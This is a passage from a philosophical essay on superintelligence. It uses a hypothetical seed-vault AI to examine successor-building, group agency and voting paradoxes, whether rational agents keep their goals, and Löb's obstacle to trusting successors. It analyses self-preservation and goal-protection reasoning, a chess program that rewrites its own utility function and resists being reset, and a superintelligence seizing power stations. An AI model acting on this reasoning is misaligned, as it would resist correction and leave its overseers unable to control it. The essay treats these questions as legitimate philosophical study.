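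Shanahan later called the essay "very speculative, slightly bonkers" in an interview (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness*). He said he had been thinking about the Buddha and wondered whether people could build something better than themselves, less hampered by ego. In an overview of his work, *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, he writes that the essay received little attention and that for years he passed it off as a bit of fun. Language models have made him think it may have more value. They play characters drawn from human writing, in which AIs often turn on their makers, so he thinks it may help if their training text also includes benevolent, enlightened AIs. A model could play an enlightened character without having given up the idea of a self, but it might still behave better than one that plays a villain.

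### Goals that don't mention a self

The main weakness in the argument for a cap is that an agent with an impersonal goal, such as the seed system's, has reason to build a better successor whether or not it believes in a self.

Giving up the idea of a self could even remove an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the seed system values each extra percentage point of seeds saved at 1 and its own survival at 20. A successor would save 7 more points but replace the present system, so building it scores 7 − 20 = −13, and the system does not build it. If the system gives up the idea of a self and so stops valuing its own survival, the score rises to 7 and it builds the successor.

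Shanahan's best reply is that giving up metaphysical thinking might change more than an agent's attitude to itself. Nāgārjuna's analysis applies to ordinary things such as seeds as well as to the self. An agent that fully accepted it might stop treating any outcome as supremely important, and then it would have no goal driving it to keep improving.

Buddhist traditions suggest that this need not happen. According to an early text, the Buddha was at first inclined not to teach after his awakening, which fits Shanahan's picture, but he changed his mind out of compassion and is said to have taught for some forty-five years. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to free all beings from suffering while holding that neither they nor the bodhisattva has an independent self. The eighth-century Indian monk Shantideva drew from the absence of a self an impersonal goal far more demanding than saving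 seeds. He argued that if pain has no owner, one should prevent it wherever it occurs, with no special preference for preventing one's own.

A defender of the cap could answer that compassion is a different motive from ambition. A compassionate AI might decide that a further explosion would cause too much suffering. But its refusal would then depend on what it expected to happen. If it expected a more capable successor to relieve more suffering, the same compassion would give it a reason to build one.

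### Whether there is only one path

Shanahan anticipated the objection that his post-reflective AI was just one possible mind among many. Bostrom had described a superintelligence that turns the earth into paperclips, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. Shanahan replied that the series from pre-reflective to reflective to post-reflective might be the only path through the space of possible minds. He reasoned as follows:

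1. Open-ended creativity may depend on coordinating a vast number of parallel processes, as a brain does.
2. A system that can focus all of them on one problem forms an integrated whole with a unity of purpose.
3. It is natural to describe such a system as conscious and able to suffer.
4. If the system is also reflective, it can hope to be free of suffering altogether.
5. If it understands the post-reflective state, it will want to reach it.

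The first step is a conjecture about cognitive architecture, which Shanahan presented only as plausible. If a system could invent things without being organised like this, the rest of the argument would not apply to it. The third step is also uncertain, because a system can coordinate its parts, and fail at what it is trying to do, without feeling anything. A paperclip maker like that would have no suffering to escape. Even one that could suffer might prefer to rewrite the part of its program that produced the pain.

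The best defence of the conjecture is that the known examples of open-ended creativity came from brains, which do work in this way. That is a reason to take it seriously, but all the examples come from one evolutionary history. Even if there is only one path, not every system has to reach its end, and Shanahan allowed that some might stop at earlier stages.

Chalmers found it striking that these advanced beings shared Shanahan's own Wittgensteinian and Buddhist sympathies. By the same reasoning, he joked, superintelligent systems would certainly be dualists like him. He thought it more likely that they would have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated.

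Shanahan's splitting and merging creatures give an independent reason why a mind might lack the idea of a lasting self. They give a weaker reason for it to give up metaphysics altogether. A creature that thinks "there is thought" can still ask how thought is related to matter and might conclude that the two are fundamentally different. Shanahan claimed only that such creatures would find it easier to stop asking.

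### Losing a motive without losing an ability

Corabi's paralysed superintelligence has goals but can't turn them into decisions. A post-reflective AI could still make decisions, but it might not want to build a successor. If the botanic gardens asked it to design one, it could. This makes the cap less secure, because people could supply the missing motive. Shanahan accepted at the outset that a human-level AI might build successors either because it wanted to or because others used it to do so, but his argument deals only with what the AI itself wants. A post-reflective AI might refuse a request, but it would need a reason to.

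The distinction would fail if agency required the kind of self that the AI had given up. Rousse argues in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* that reflective self-consciousness involves a unified standpoint from which a subject forms a view of how things are, judges it by standards of truth and value, and revises it in response to reasons. Without such a standpoint, the seed system might hold conflicting beliefs about a fungus and lose the ability to reconcile them.

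But a system can have a unified standpoint without having a separate and lasting self. It can compare two reports, notice that they conflict and correct one, as long as the same process has access to both. It also needs a practical way to locate itself. A copy that knew every fact about the network except which copy it was wouldn't know which vault's heating it controlled. Shanahan's post-reflective AI keeps this practical knowledge, and his creatures have stable periods in which to reason. If they merged so often that they never finished a thought, they would lose the ability to plan.

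Shanahan's account of creativity is also in tension with his cap. If a superior mind needs unity of purpose, a post-reflective AI must either keep that unity, and perhaps with it a reason to improve itself, or lose it and become less capable. Shanahan could reply that unity of purpose may mean only that the whole system concentrates on its current task, as a cook can give a meal their full attention without wanting to open a larger kitchen. Such an AI could remain highly capable without having a long-term project that required a successor.

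Whether such an AI has collapsed depends on which goals it has lost. If the seed system stops caring about its own survival but still tends the vaults, it may be more reliable as a result. If it also stops caring about the seeds, it has lost the goal the gardens gave it and has collapsed, even if it could still run every vault perfectly when asked.

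## Whether many parts make one agent

When we say what the seed system cares about, we assume that there is one system that cares. But the gardens' computers are in several countries, each vault has its own copy of the program, and each copy may have parts with different jobs. Whether these are one agent, a team of agents or just equipment depends on what it takes for many parts to make one agent.

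### When several things compose one thing

In *When Are Objects Parts?*, the philosopher van Inwagen (1987) asked what one would have to do to several objects to get them to compose something. He called this the Special Composition Question. Bricks, for example, compose a house if each brick is part of it, no two bricks overlap, and every part of the house overlaps at least one brick. Answering the question requires saying only when composition happens, which is easier than saying what composition is. Similarly, someone can know that every number except zero has a reciprocal without knowing what a reciprocal is.

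Several things might always compose a whole, never compose one, or compose one only under some condition. Common sense favours the third view. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition*, iron girders compose the Eiffel Tower, but the tower and the Great Pyramid of Giza don't compose anything together.

It is hard to say what condition parts must meet to make up one object. Contact seems too weak, because no new object appears when two people shake hands. Van Inwagen thought that stronger bonds made no difference. If the two people's fingers became paralysed so that nobody could pull them apart, or if glue held their hands together, he thought there would still be only two people. He thought the same of twins whom a surgeon had joined at the wrist so perfectly that nobody could find the boundary.

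Requiring the parts to be bonded together also rules out too much. A bikini is made of two separate pieces, and the United States includes Hawaii. The seed system is scattered in the same way. Any condition for when parts make up one object also has to account for gradual loss. Suppose the gardens unplug the system's 10,000 machines one at a time. If removing a single machine can never end the object, the object would last until no machines were left.

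In a later book, van Inwagen concluded that things compose something only if their joint activity constitutes a life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects*, he thought this was the best answer that let him exist as a physical thing while avoiding the problems of its rivals. His answer implies that there are no tables, planets or computers, so no object is the seed system.

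He rejected "never" because he existed and had parts. Against "always", he pointed out that the atoms that had composed him ten years earlier still existed, spread thinly around the Earth. If every collection of atoms composes something at all times, and the same atoms always compose the same thing, then he would now be a shell of scattered atoms about eight thousand miles across. This argument assumes that objects don't have stages spread out over time, so someone who accepts Lewis's account of persons could resist it.

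### Composing an object and composing an agent

None of these answers settles how many agents there are. If things always compose something, there is an object made up of the seed system and the Moon, but the Moon contributes nothing to any plan for the seeds. So things can be parts of one object without being parts of one agent.

Composing a single object may not be necessary for acting as one agent either. If van Inwagen's later answer is right, the machines compose nothing, but they still work together to keep the freezers cold. To predict which vault will get the only spare pump, we still need to know what the machines are jointly trying to achieve.

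The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit judge whether a system is an agent by how it works. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual test, which is that the system must represent the world, have goals and be able to act on them. Firms, courts and countries can meet it. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't, and neither do workers who strike together, because what each worker wants can explain the strike.

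List treats some groups as real agents because social scientists can't otherwise explain their behaviour. Economists apply the same models of rational choice to firms as to individuals, and international relations scholars apply them to states. He argues that needing a property to explain something is a provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity.

He calls group agents a special case of AI that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. Conversely, copies of the seed system can form a group agent, as the members of a court can, if they share information and settle on common plans, wherever their machines are.

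One may doubt that a group is anything more than its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals synchronise their intentions. If facts about individuals explained everything a group does, "group agent" would be only a shorthand. List replies that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

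### Three modules and a vote

Suppose three modules inside the seed system vote on a plan to heat a vault. All three accept that the system should carry out the plan only if it is safe and serves the goal.

| | The plan is safe | The plan serves the goal | Carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

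Each module's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the majority holds both that the plan meets the two requirements and that the system shouldn't carry it out. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already found the pattern in courts, where three judges might decide by majority that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant was not liable.

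In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each would support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the purchase, even though two of the three accept each claim. If the company bases its decision on the majority view of each claim, it will buy the equipment against the judgement of every employee. List has this kind of case in mind when he says that a group's views can differ from those of all its members.

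Majority voting is not the only method that has this problem. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of votes from members who are each consistent and answer every question;
- give every member equal weight;
- apply the same rule to every claim, looking only at the votes on that claim;
- always produce a consistent set of answers to all the questions, including whatever follows from them.

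With three modules, the proof is short. Because the rule gives every module equal weight and treats all claims alike, only the number of yes votes can determine whether it accepts a claim. In the example, three claims get exactly two yes votes each: that the plan is safe, that it serves the goal, and that the first two claims are not both true. The rule must therefore accept all three, which is a contradiction, or reject all three, which requires it to accept that the plan is unsafe and doesn't serve the goal, and also that it is safe and does serve the goal.

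Majority votes on unrelated yes-or-no questions don't contradict each other. According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), they can when the questions include three or more claims that can't all be true together, even though any smaller selection of them can. Most plans of any complexity involve such claims.

### Ways out and what they cost

The modules could discuss the plan until their views fit together better. If module 3 also came to believe that the plan didn't serve the goal, the majority would hold that the plan is safe, doesn't serve the goal and shouldn't go ahead, which is consistent. In general, majority voting among an odd number of voters won't create an inconsistency if one can line the voters up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. The majority then always agrees with the middle voter. But discussion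 may not produce this pattern, and modules that learn to agree may stop catching each other's mistakes.

The system could put one module in charge. The system's judgements would then be as consistent as that module's, but nothing would correct the module if it were wrong. In a milder version, the module would decide only when the votes conflict.

Another option is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion. The system would then heat the vault, even though two of the three modules oppose it. This method also rewards dishonest voting. Module 3 judges that the plan serves the goal but is unsafe. If it votes that the plan doesn't serve the goal, that premise loses two to one, and the system doesn't heat the vault, which is the outcome module 3 favors.

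The order of the votes also matters, because whoever sets it can choose the outcome. Suppose the modules first vote against carrying out the plan and then vote that it is safe. To stay consistent, the system has to conclude that the plan doesn't serve the goal, although two modules would vote that it does.

Raising the threshold so that the system accepts a claim only when more than two-thirds of its modules support it guarantees consistency in this case. With three modules, that means all three must agree. Here they don't all agree on any claim, so the system reaches no view on safety, on the goal or on what to do. List and Pettit describe a group in this condition as being in "a state of suspended animation", which closely resembles the paralysis that Corabi predicted.

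Another method picks the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the modules' answers. Adopting any one module's answers produces four disagreements in total, and answering no to everything produces five. The system therefore needs another rule to break the tie among the three modules.

An AI's designers can accept some of these drawbacks more easily than a democracy can. They don't have to give every module an equal say, and they can inspect a module for dishonesty in ways that nobody can inspect a judge. They can also replace votes with probabilities, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose module 1 gives each premise a probability of 0.9, while modules 2 and 3 each give 0.9 to the premise they accept and 0.2 to the one they reject. If each module treats the premises as independent, the probabilities that both are true are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.18, with an average of 0.39. If heating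 gains 10 when both are true and loses 5 otherwise, its expected value is 0.39 × 10 − 0.61 × 5 = 0.85, so the system should heat the vault.

Averaging can waste evidence, as it did with the wheat tests, and it requires the modules to agree on what the outcomes are worth, but it gives the system one coherent set of probabilities to act on. The discursive dilemma shows how a badly organised superintelligence could become incoherent even if every part of it reasoned well, but it gives no reason to think that a system with many parts must be badly organised.

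### Committees inside one mind

List notes that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky drew a parallel between societies and minds in 1986. One can model an agent with conflicting goals as a committee of subagents, each with a consistent goal of its own.

Omohundro's traveller, who keeps circling between three American cities, could be such a committee. Suppose its members rank the cities as follows:

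| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
| Member 2 | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
| Member 3 | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

Every member has a sensible ranking, but two of the three prefer Memphis to New York, two prefer New York to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Memphis. If they settle each move by majority vote, they will go from Chicago to New York to Memphis and back to Chicago, over and over. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, any method of combining rankings that always avoids cycles and meets a few other modest conditions lets one member dictate the group's choices.

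A system whose subagents each have a veto doesn't have circular preferences, but it can miss opportunities. Suppose one subagent wants to save orchids and another wants to save barley. Somebody offers the system 40 packets of orchid seed in exchange for 10 packets of barley, and the barley subagent vetoes the trade. The next day somebody offers 40 packets of barley for 10 of orchids, and the orchid subagent vetoes that. If the system had accepted both offers, it would have had 30 more packets of each.

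The subagents could avoid this by agreeing on an exchange rate. If they value a packet of either kind equally, each offer is a gain of 30 and the committee accepts both. Its choices are then indistinguishable from those of a single agent with one utility function.

But the rate has to stay fixed. If influence depended on computing power and the orchid subagent acquired more machines, the system would gradually come to favour orchids, even though nobody had rewritten its goals.

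### One consciousness or several

A group can meet List's test for agency without being conscious, so the number of agents in a system needn't match the number of conscious minds. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main pathway between the two halves of a patient's brain, usually to treat severe epilepsy. These split-brain patients seem much like other people in daily life, but less so in experiments.

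New Books Network's introduction to *Self-Consciousness and Split Brains*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, describes a test in which experimenters show a split-brain patient one thing on the right and another on the left. The patient may be aware only of the one on the right. But if the experimenters ask for a drawing with the left hand, the hand draws what was on the left. Schechter concludes that the patient has two minds and two perspectives and is two intentional agents, but is only one person.

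Schechter's case for a single person draws on how the patient uses the word "I". The left half of the brain does almost all the talking. In her Brains Blog post *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she observes that it says "I" about anything either half has done. It may ask "Why did I do that?" about a movement the right half caused, but it never blames the right half as if it were somebody else.

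Many people resist the claim that a split-brain patient has two minds. *Split brains* (Schechter, 2017) lists several reasons, including the belief that consciousness must be unified, the mental processes that still connect the two halves of the brain, and worries about the moral and legal consequences. Schechter thinks most of the arguments rest on the fact that the patient seems to be one person.

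If Schechter is right, the numbers of minds, agents and persons in one human being can differ. The seed system's copies might also say "I" about anything that any of them had done. But the two halves of a brain have to cooperate because they share one body, which can't walk in two directions at once. Copies in Norway and Kenya can act separately, so they could work against each other even if they used "I" in this way.

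The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if conscious beings are wholly material, as materialism holds, the United States is probably conscious. Its citizens exchange huge amounts of information, and the country as a whole responds to threats and opportunities. To weaken the assumption that a conscious being must be in one piece, he imagines aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that communicate by light. The seed system would resemble these aliens more closely than the United States does.

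List (2016), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion about groups. He uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. Under the theory, only one of any set of overlapping systems can be conscious, so a firm would not be conscious because its employees' brains are more tightly integrated than the firm is. If the theory applied to the seed system, fast links within each data centre and slow links between them would suggest several conscious minds, or none, rather than one.

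This dispute matters for how many beings could suffer if the system went wrong, but it has little bearing on whether the system will save the barley. A firm that feels nothing can keep a contract, and so can two conscious copies with a common plan.

### What distance does to a large mind

No signal can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres a second. A signal therefore needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the world, about 20,000 kilometres away. In that time, a processor that takes one billion steps a second completes about 67 million. A signal to the Moon takes 1.3 seconds, long enough for 1.3 billion steps. Signals in ordinary optical cables are slower, because light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

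A human brain hardly has this problem. Signals usually cross it in a few hundredths of a second or less, and most neurons fire once or not at all in that time. On a scale where each of the machine's steps lasts one second, a message to the far side of the world would take more than two years.

A worldwide mind that confirmed every step with its most distant part would wait at least 133 milliseconds for each reply, so it could take at most seven or eight steps a second. To go faster, it would have to let its parts act on old information.

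Suppose the vaults in Kenya and Australia each need a pump and there is one spare in Norway. If both order it as soon as their own pumps fail, both will expect a pump that only one can receive. They could instead ask Norway to reserve it, then wait for an answer. That prevents the conflict, but it fails if a storm cuts the cable. Engineers who design databases across many sites face the same choice. When a link breaks, each side must either stop serving some requests or risk giving answers that conflict with the other side's.

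Faster processors fit more steps into the same delay, but the number of steps doesn't always matter. If the system takes ten seconds to choose the best plan for a vault, waiting 133 milliseconds for news adds just over 1 per cent to that time. The delay also matters little when seeds take years to die and a pump takes days to arrive. Distance is a serious limit only when the system must respond faster than its parts can communicate, as it might when trading shares or fighting another fast machine.

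The system could also do its fastest thinking at one site, which would make plans for the vaults to carry out. Light crosses a building 300 metres wide in a millionth of a second, in which the system takes about a thousand steps. But a fire at that site would leave the vaults without a planner, which is one of the dangers that copies are meant to protect against.

### Firms and armies

Human organisations have coped with much longer delays. In the age of sail, a letter between the East India Company's directors in London and their officials in India could take half a year. The directors couldn't approve each decision, so they issued general instructions and judged the results later. The company still traded, fought wars and made treaties.

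A group can remain an agent even when its members disagree. List points out that a firm's members may disagree about its goals and struggle for power inside it. The firm remains an agent as long as people need to treat it as one to explain what it does.

These examples weaken the claim that a large superintelligence must break apart, but they also show that delays in communication can do harm. In January 1815, British and American armies fought at New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news hadn't yet crossed the Atlantic. Both countries were still agents, but hundreds of soldiers died in a battle that neither government had reason to want by then.

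The East India Company had a different problem. Many of its officials used their posts to enrich themselves. They did this because of their own goals, though delay made it hard to detect. Copies of the seed system that all want the seeds preserved have no such motive to cheat, but they could still act on out-of-date news, as the two armies did.

### How much unity an agent needs

How unified a system needs to be depends on its task. Suppose ten vaults each have an independent 90 per cent chance of doing their part of a plan on time. If each vault only looks after its own seeds, so that no part depends on another, about 90 per cent of the work gets done. If the plan fails unless all ten do their part, it has only about a 35 per cent chance of success. A superintelligence's plan to seize many power stations at once, without warning, would be of the second kind, so weak unity would make the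 superintelligence less dangerous in that respect.

Weak unity makes other dangers worse. If a hundred copies can each release an untested chemical, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. Requiring them to agree could prevent most of these mistakes.

An organisation can also do great harm without any plan. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found careless safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List concludes that it can make sense to hold the company itself responsible, and that the same might be true of some AI systems.

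People who rely on a system need it to be unified enough to keep its promises. Rousse argues that holding someone accountable assumes a subject who persists and owns its commitments, and that retraining, restoring old versions and running many instances in parallel disrupt both. If the copy in Norway promises the gardens never to use heat, the promise gives them little assurance unless the copy in Kenya also treats it as binding. A firm handles this by making its contracts bind every branch, and the gardens could do much the same by giving all the copies one list of commitments that no single copy may change.

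The degree of unity can vary from one decision to another. Each vault could manage its own freezers on its own authority, while two vaults would have to agree before heat was used. If each vault made a bad decision one time in a hundred, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only one time in ten thousand. But copies of one program given the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second vault's consent would add little protection unless that vault ran a different program.

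## Whether an agent would keep its goals and trust its successors

No matter how the seed system organises its parts, it can protect the collection for a hundred years only if its later versions still aim to do so. Bostrom and Omohundro expected a rational agent to keep its goals, because a goal is usually less likely to be achieved if the agent gives it up. Some philosophers now deny that rationality requires this. A separate difficulty comes from mathematical logic. An agent may want its successor to share its goal but be unable to prove that the successor will pursue that goal.

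### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Someone who wants to catch the eight o'clock train but stays in bed until nine has failed at means-rationality, while someone who spends their life counting grains of sand may have failed at ends-rationality, however efficiently they count.

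The usual argument for goal preservation has to rest only on the agent's rationality about means. Most people who make the argument also accept the orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a superintelligence has good reasons for its final goal. If it did choose its final goals for reasons, it might also find a reason to drop the one it had.

An example illustrates Southan and colleagues' case against the argument. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints half the wall and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants to paint, and the wall stays half blue.

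On the first day, Marian had the goal and did that day's painting. On the second day she did nothing towards the goal, but she had dropped it by then, and means-rationality doesn't require people to pursue goals they don't have. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't fail to take the means her goals require merely by dropping a goal.

The obvious objection is that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knew it would be blue only if she pressed. Suppose she had instead needed to order a ladder on the first day to reach the top of the wall on the second. Failing to order it would have been a mistake on the first day, even though it would have affected the wall only on the second. Keeping the goal looks like a means to a blue wall, just as the ladder would be.

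Southan and colleagues accept that agents should normally secure the means they will need later, except when the means is the goal itself. If Marian has no ladder, she will wake up with a goal she can't achieve, but if she hasn't pressed the button, she will wake up without the goal. She may then fail to do what she once wanted, but she will never have the goal and have failed to achieve it at the same time.

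This reply ties irrationality too closely to failure. If rain washes the paint off, Marian fails without having been irrational. She could also forget to order the ladder and still succeed because a neighbour happens to lend her one. Her rationality depends on whether she takes the steps she knows her goal requires, and on the first day she doesn't take them.

Many philosophers take the rule about means to forbid the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending that means. A person can comply by adopting the means or by giving up the end. A defender could appeal to this reading, on which Marian would break no rule if she changed her mind about the wall and then ignored the button. But in the example she keeps the goal until nightfall, so for several hours she has the forbidden combination.

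Whether those hours count also depends on what makes the rule apply. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks it applies to what a person is already intentionally doing. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero objects that this is too narrow, because people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend but haven't begun. If he is right, Marian would be at fault even if she had never opened the paint.

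Andreou (2023) examines another of Tenenbaum's ideas, that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who means to write a book may have a good enough reason each morning to start tomorrow, and still have no book after twenty years. Critics of the timing problem could use this idea to argue that Marian might have made a mistake over the two days taken together, even if she made none at any particular moment. They would need to explain why a student who thinks carefully and gives up medicine for music isn't irrational by the same standard.

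The timing problem is a narrower objection than it may seem. Southan and colleagues don't deny that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. They allow that an agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. A person who stops caring about their health may suffer for it, and a person who thinks murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become indifferent to it. A superintelligence without well-being or moral beliefs would have neither reason. The argument concerns deliberate changes of goal, not the accidental drift that researchers have begun to measure in current systems.

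### What randomly chosen goals would favour

Even if an agent can rationally drop its goals, most goals might still give it a reason to keep them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. The draw favours no outcome over any other, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants the rest. Gallow then works out how likely her desires are to favour each option in a given decision.

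In the simplest case, Sia will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and cares only about which one she gets. If she keeps her present desires, she will take whichever prize she now prefers. If she changes them, she will take *a*. Half of the possible desires favour *a*, and with these she doesn't mind whether she changes. The other half favour *b*, and with these she would rather keep her present desires, so she has no reason to prefer the change in either case.

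Sia might also care about the change itself, because she enjoys novelty or hates it. Three outcomes then matter: getting *a* unchanged, getting *b* unchanged, and getting *a* after changing. Keeping her desires gives her the better of the first two, and changing them gives her the third. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If the draw is symmetric across the three outcomes, each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so the chance is two in three. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven.

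In other decisions, an agent does better by letting its goals change. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia has two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left gives her the goal of pressing right as often as possible, and pressing right restores her original goal. If she always presses the button she currently wants to press, half her presses will be on the left. If she tries to protect her original goal, she must press only the right button, so she will never press left.

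Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals. But he acknowledges that he can't say how often Sia would face a decision that favours keeping her desires, because he assigned probabilities only to her desires and not to the decisions she might face. Drawing Sia's desires at random is also an idealisation, since developers train a system for particular tasks and its goals will probably be related to those tasks.

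Tarsney lists goal preservation among the proposed convergent goals, but his theorems about power don't test it, because he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change. His treatment of survival suggests a way to extend the theorems. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually produce the result that its destruction would have produced, and it also has other options. Similarly, an agent that changes its goal will act as the new goal recommends. If it kept its old goal, it could still act that way if that seemed best, or it could act differently.

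Tarsney shows that agents may accept some loss or risk to keep a wider range of options, so by the same reasoning they may do the same to protect their goals. This reasoning fails when other people respond to the goal itself. If the gardens would switch off any system that still had the old goal, a system that kept it would lose options that a changed system would have.

An agent also won't necessarily do what would help it achieve its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point about power, noting that an agent may have several goals and be unwilling to sacrifice the others for something that raises its chance of achieving one. Gallow similarly remarks that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire.

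The same applies to protecting a goal. Suppose the seed system could guard its program against tampering, which would raise the expected share of surviving seeds from 88 to 90 per cent. If it also has a goal of saving electricity, and it values the electricity needed for guarding as much as a 5-point rise in seed survival, it will leave the program unguarded.

### How an agent scores its own future

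Whether an actual machine would keep its goals depends on how it evaluates its options. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts on the world at each step and can also rewrite either its rule for choosing later actions or its utility function. They don't count ordinary learning as a rewrite, because a program that learns from experience may be following one fixed rule throughout.

Suppose an agent wants paperclips and could make at most 200. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make 100, so its score is 0.5 out of 1. It could instead switch to a trivial goal that gives a perfect score whatever happens, but it would then make no paperclips. The agent's choice depends on whether it judges the future by its current goal or by the goal it would have then, and on whether it foresees how the switch would change its behaviour.

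| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop making paperclips | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, but assuming that it will carry on as before | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The realistic agent refuses the switch, while the hedonistic agent accepts it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent's mistake with a chess program that its designers reward for legal moves and wins. The program discovers a bug in the text interface where it enters its moves, and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. A hedonistic superintelligence could therefore lose its original goal and still resist attempts to restore it.

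A hedonistic agent always has a trivial goal available to adopt. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for any behavior, there is a utility function that gives it the maximum score. The seed system could adopt the goal of doing whatever its program already does, and it would then achieve its goal perfectly even if every seed died.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to switching goals, so it would accept an offer of one paperclip to adopt the trivial goal. It would expect to end up with 101 paperclips but would end up with one.

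Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its rewrites and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that such an agent, if it chooses optimally, makes no rewrite that matters to its behaviour. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might discourage useful changes such as making the agent's code run faster.

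The proof covers what an agent chooses given its beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover as having modified itself if it drives into a rock and damages its own computer. A rover that hadn't seen the rock would do this no matter how carefully it judged its options.

Their distinction also helps explain the disagreement about Marian. If her goal is that the wall be blue, pressing the button scores 1 by that goal and not pressing scores 0. If she only wants never to fail at a goal while she has it, both choices get the highest score. Southan and colleagues think means-rationality requires only that she avoid this kind of failure. AI researchers who expect systems to preserve their goals usually have the first kind of goal in mind.

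An engineer who built a realistic agent could therefore predict, without first settling what rationality requires, that the agent would protect its goal. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the broader claim that *every* rational agent would protect its goal, whatever its design. People need that broader claim to make predictions about a superintelligence whose design nobody yet knows.

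### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

If the seed system is a realistic agent and wants to build a successor with the same goal, it needs grounds for trusting that successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, considers agents that act only when they can prove that an action serves their goal. The successor would have the same standard but be better at finding proofs. Its maker can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since it would hardly need a successor if it could. The maker therefore has to approve the successor's general way of making decisions.

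The seed system knows that its successor will heat a vault only after proving that heating serves the goal. To conclude that any such heating will serve the goal, the seed system must assume that whatever its successor proves is true. If the two use the same axioms and rules of proof, the seed system must then assume that whatever its own system proves is true. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why the seed system can't prove this assumption.

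Let T be a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and let it be strong enough for basic arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, because one can represent proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem concerns any statement P:

*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

So T can vouch for its own proofs of P only when it can already prove P outright. It follows in a few steps that no consistent system can vouch for all its proofs:

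1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P.
2. One such statement is 0 = 1, so T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.
4. T also proves that 0 is not equal to 1, so T is inconsistent.

The theorem itself has a short proof, which uses a sentence about its own provability. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P", as the theorem requires. The rest of the proof goes like this:

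1. Within T, imagine that T proves S. T then proves "if T proves S, then P", because S is equivalent to that.
2. T also proves that T proves S, because T can check any of its own proofs. Putting these together, T proves P.
3. By the supposition, P follows. So T has now established "if T proves S, then P" without assuming anything further.
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T proves S. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves S", and P follows.

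The seed system therefore can't show in general that its successor's proofs about heating are correct. T might prove only truths, but an agent using T can't prove that it does. The seed system would instead have to find its own proof that each of the successor's actions served the goal, which defeats the purpose of building something better at finding proofs.

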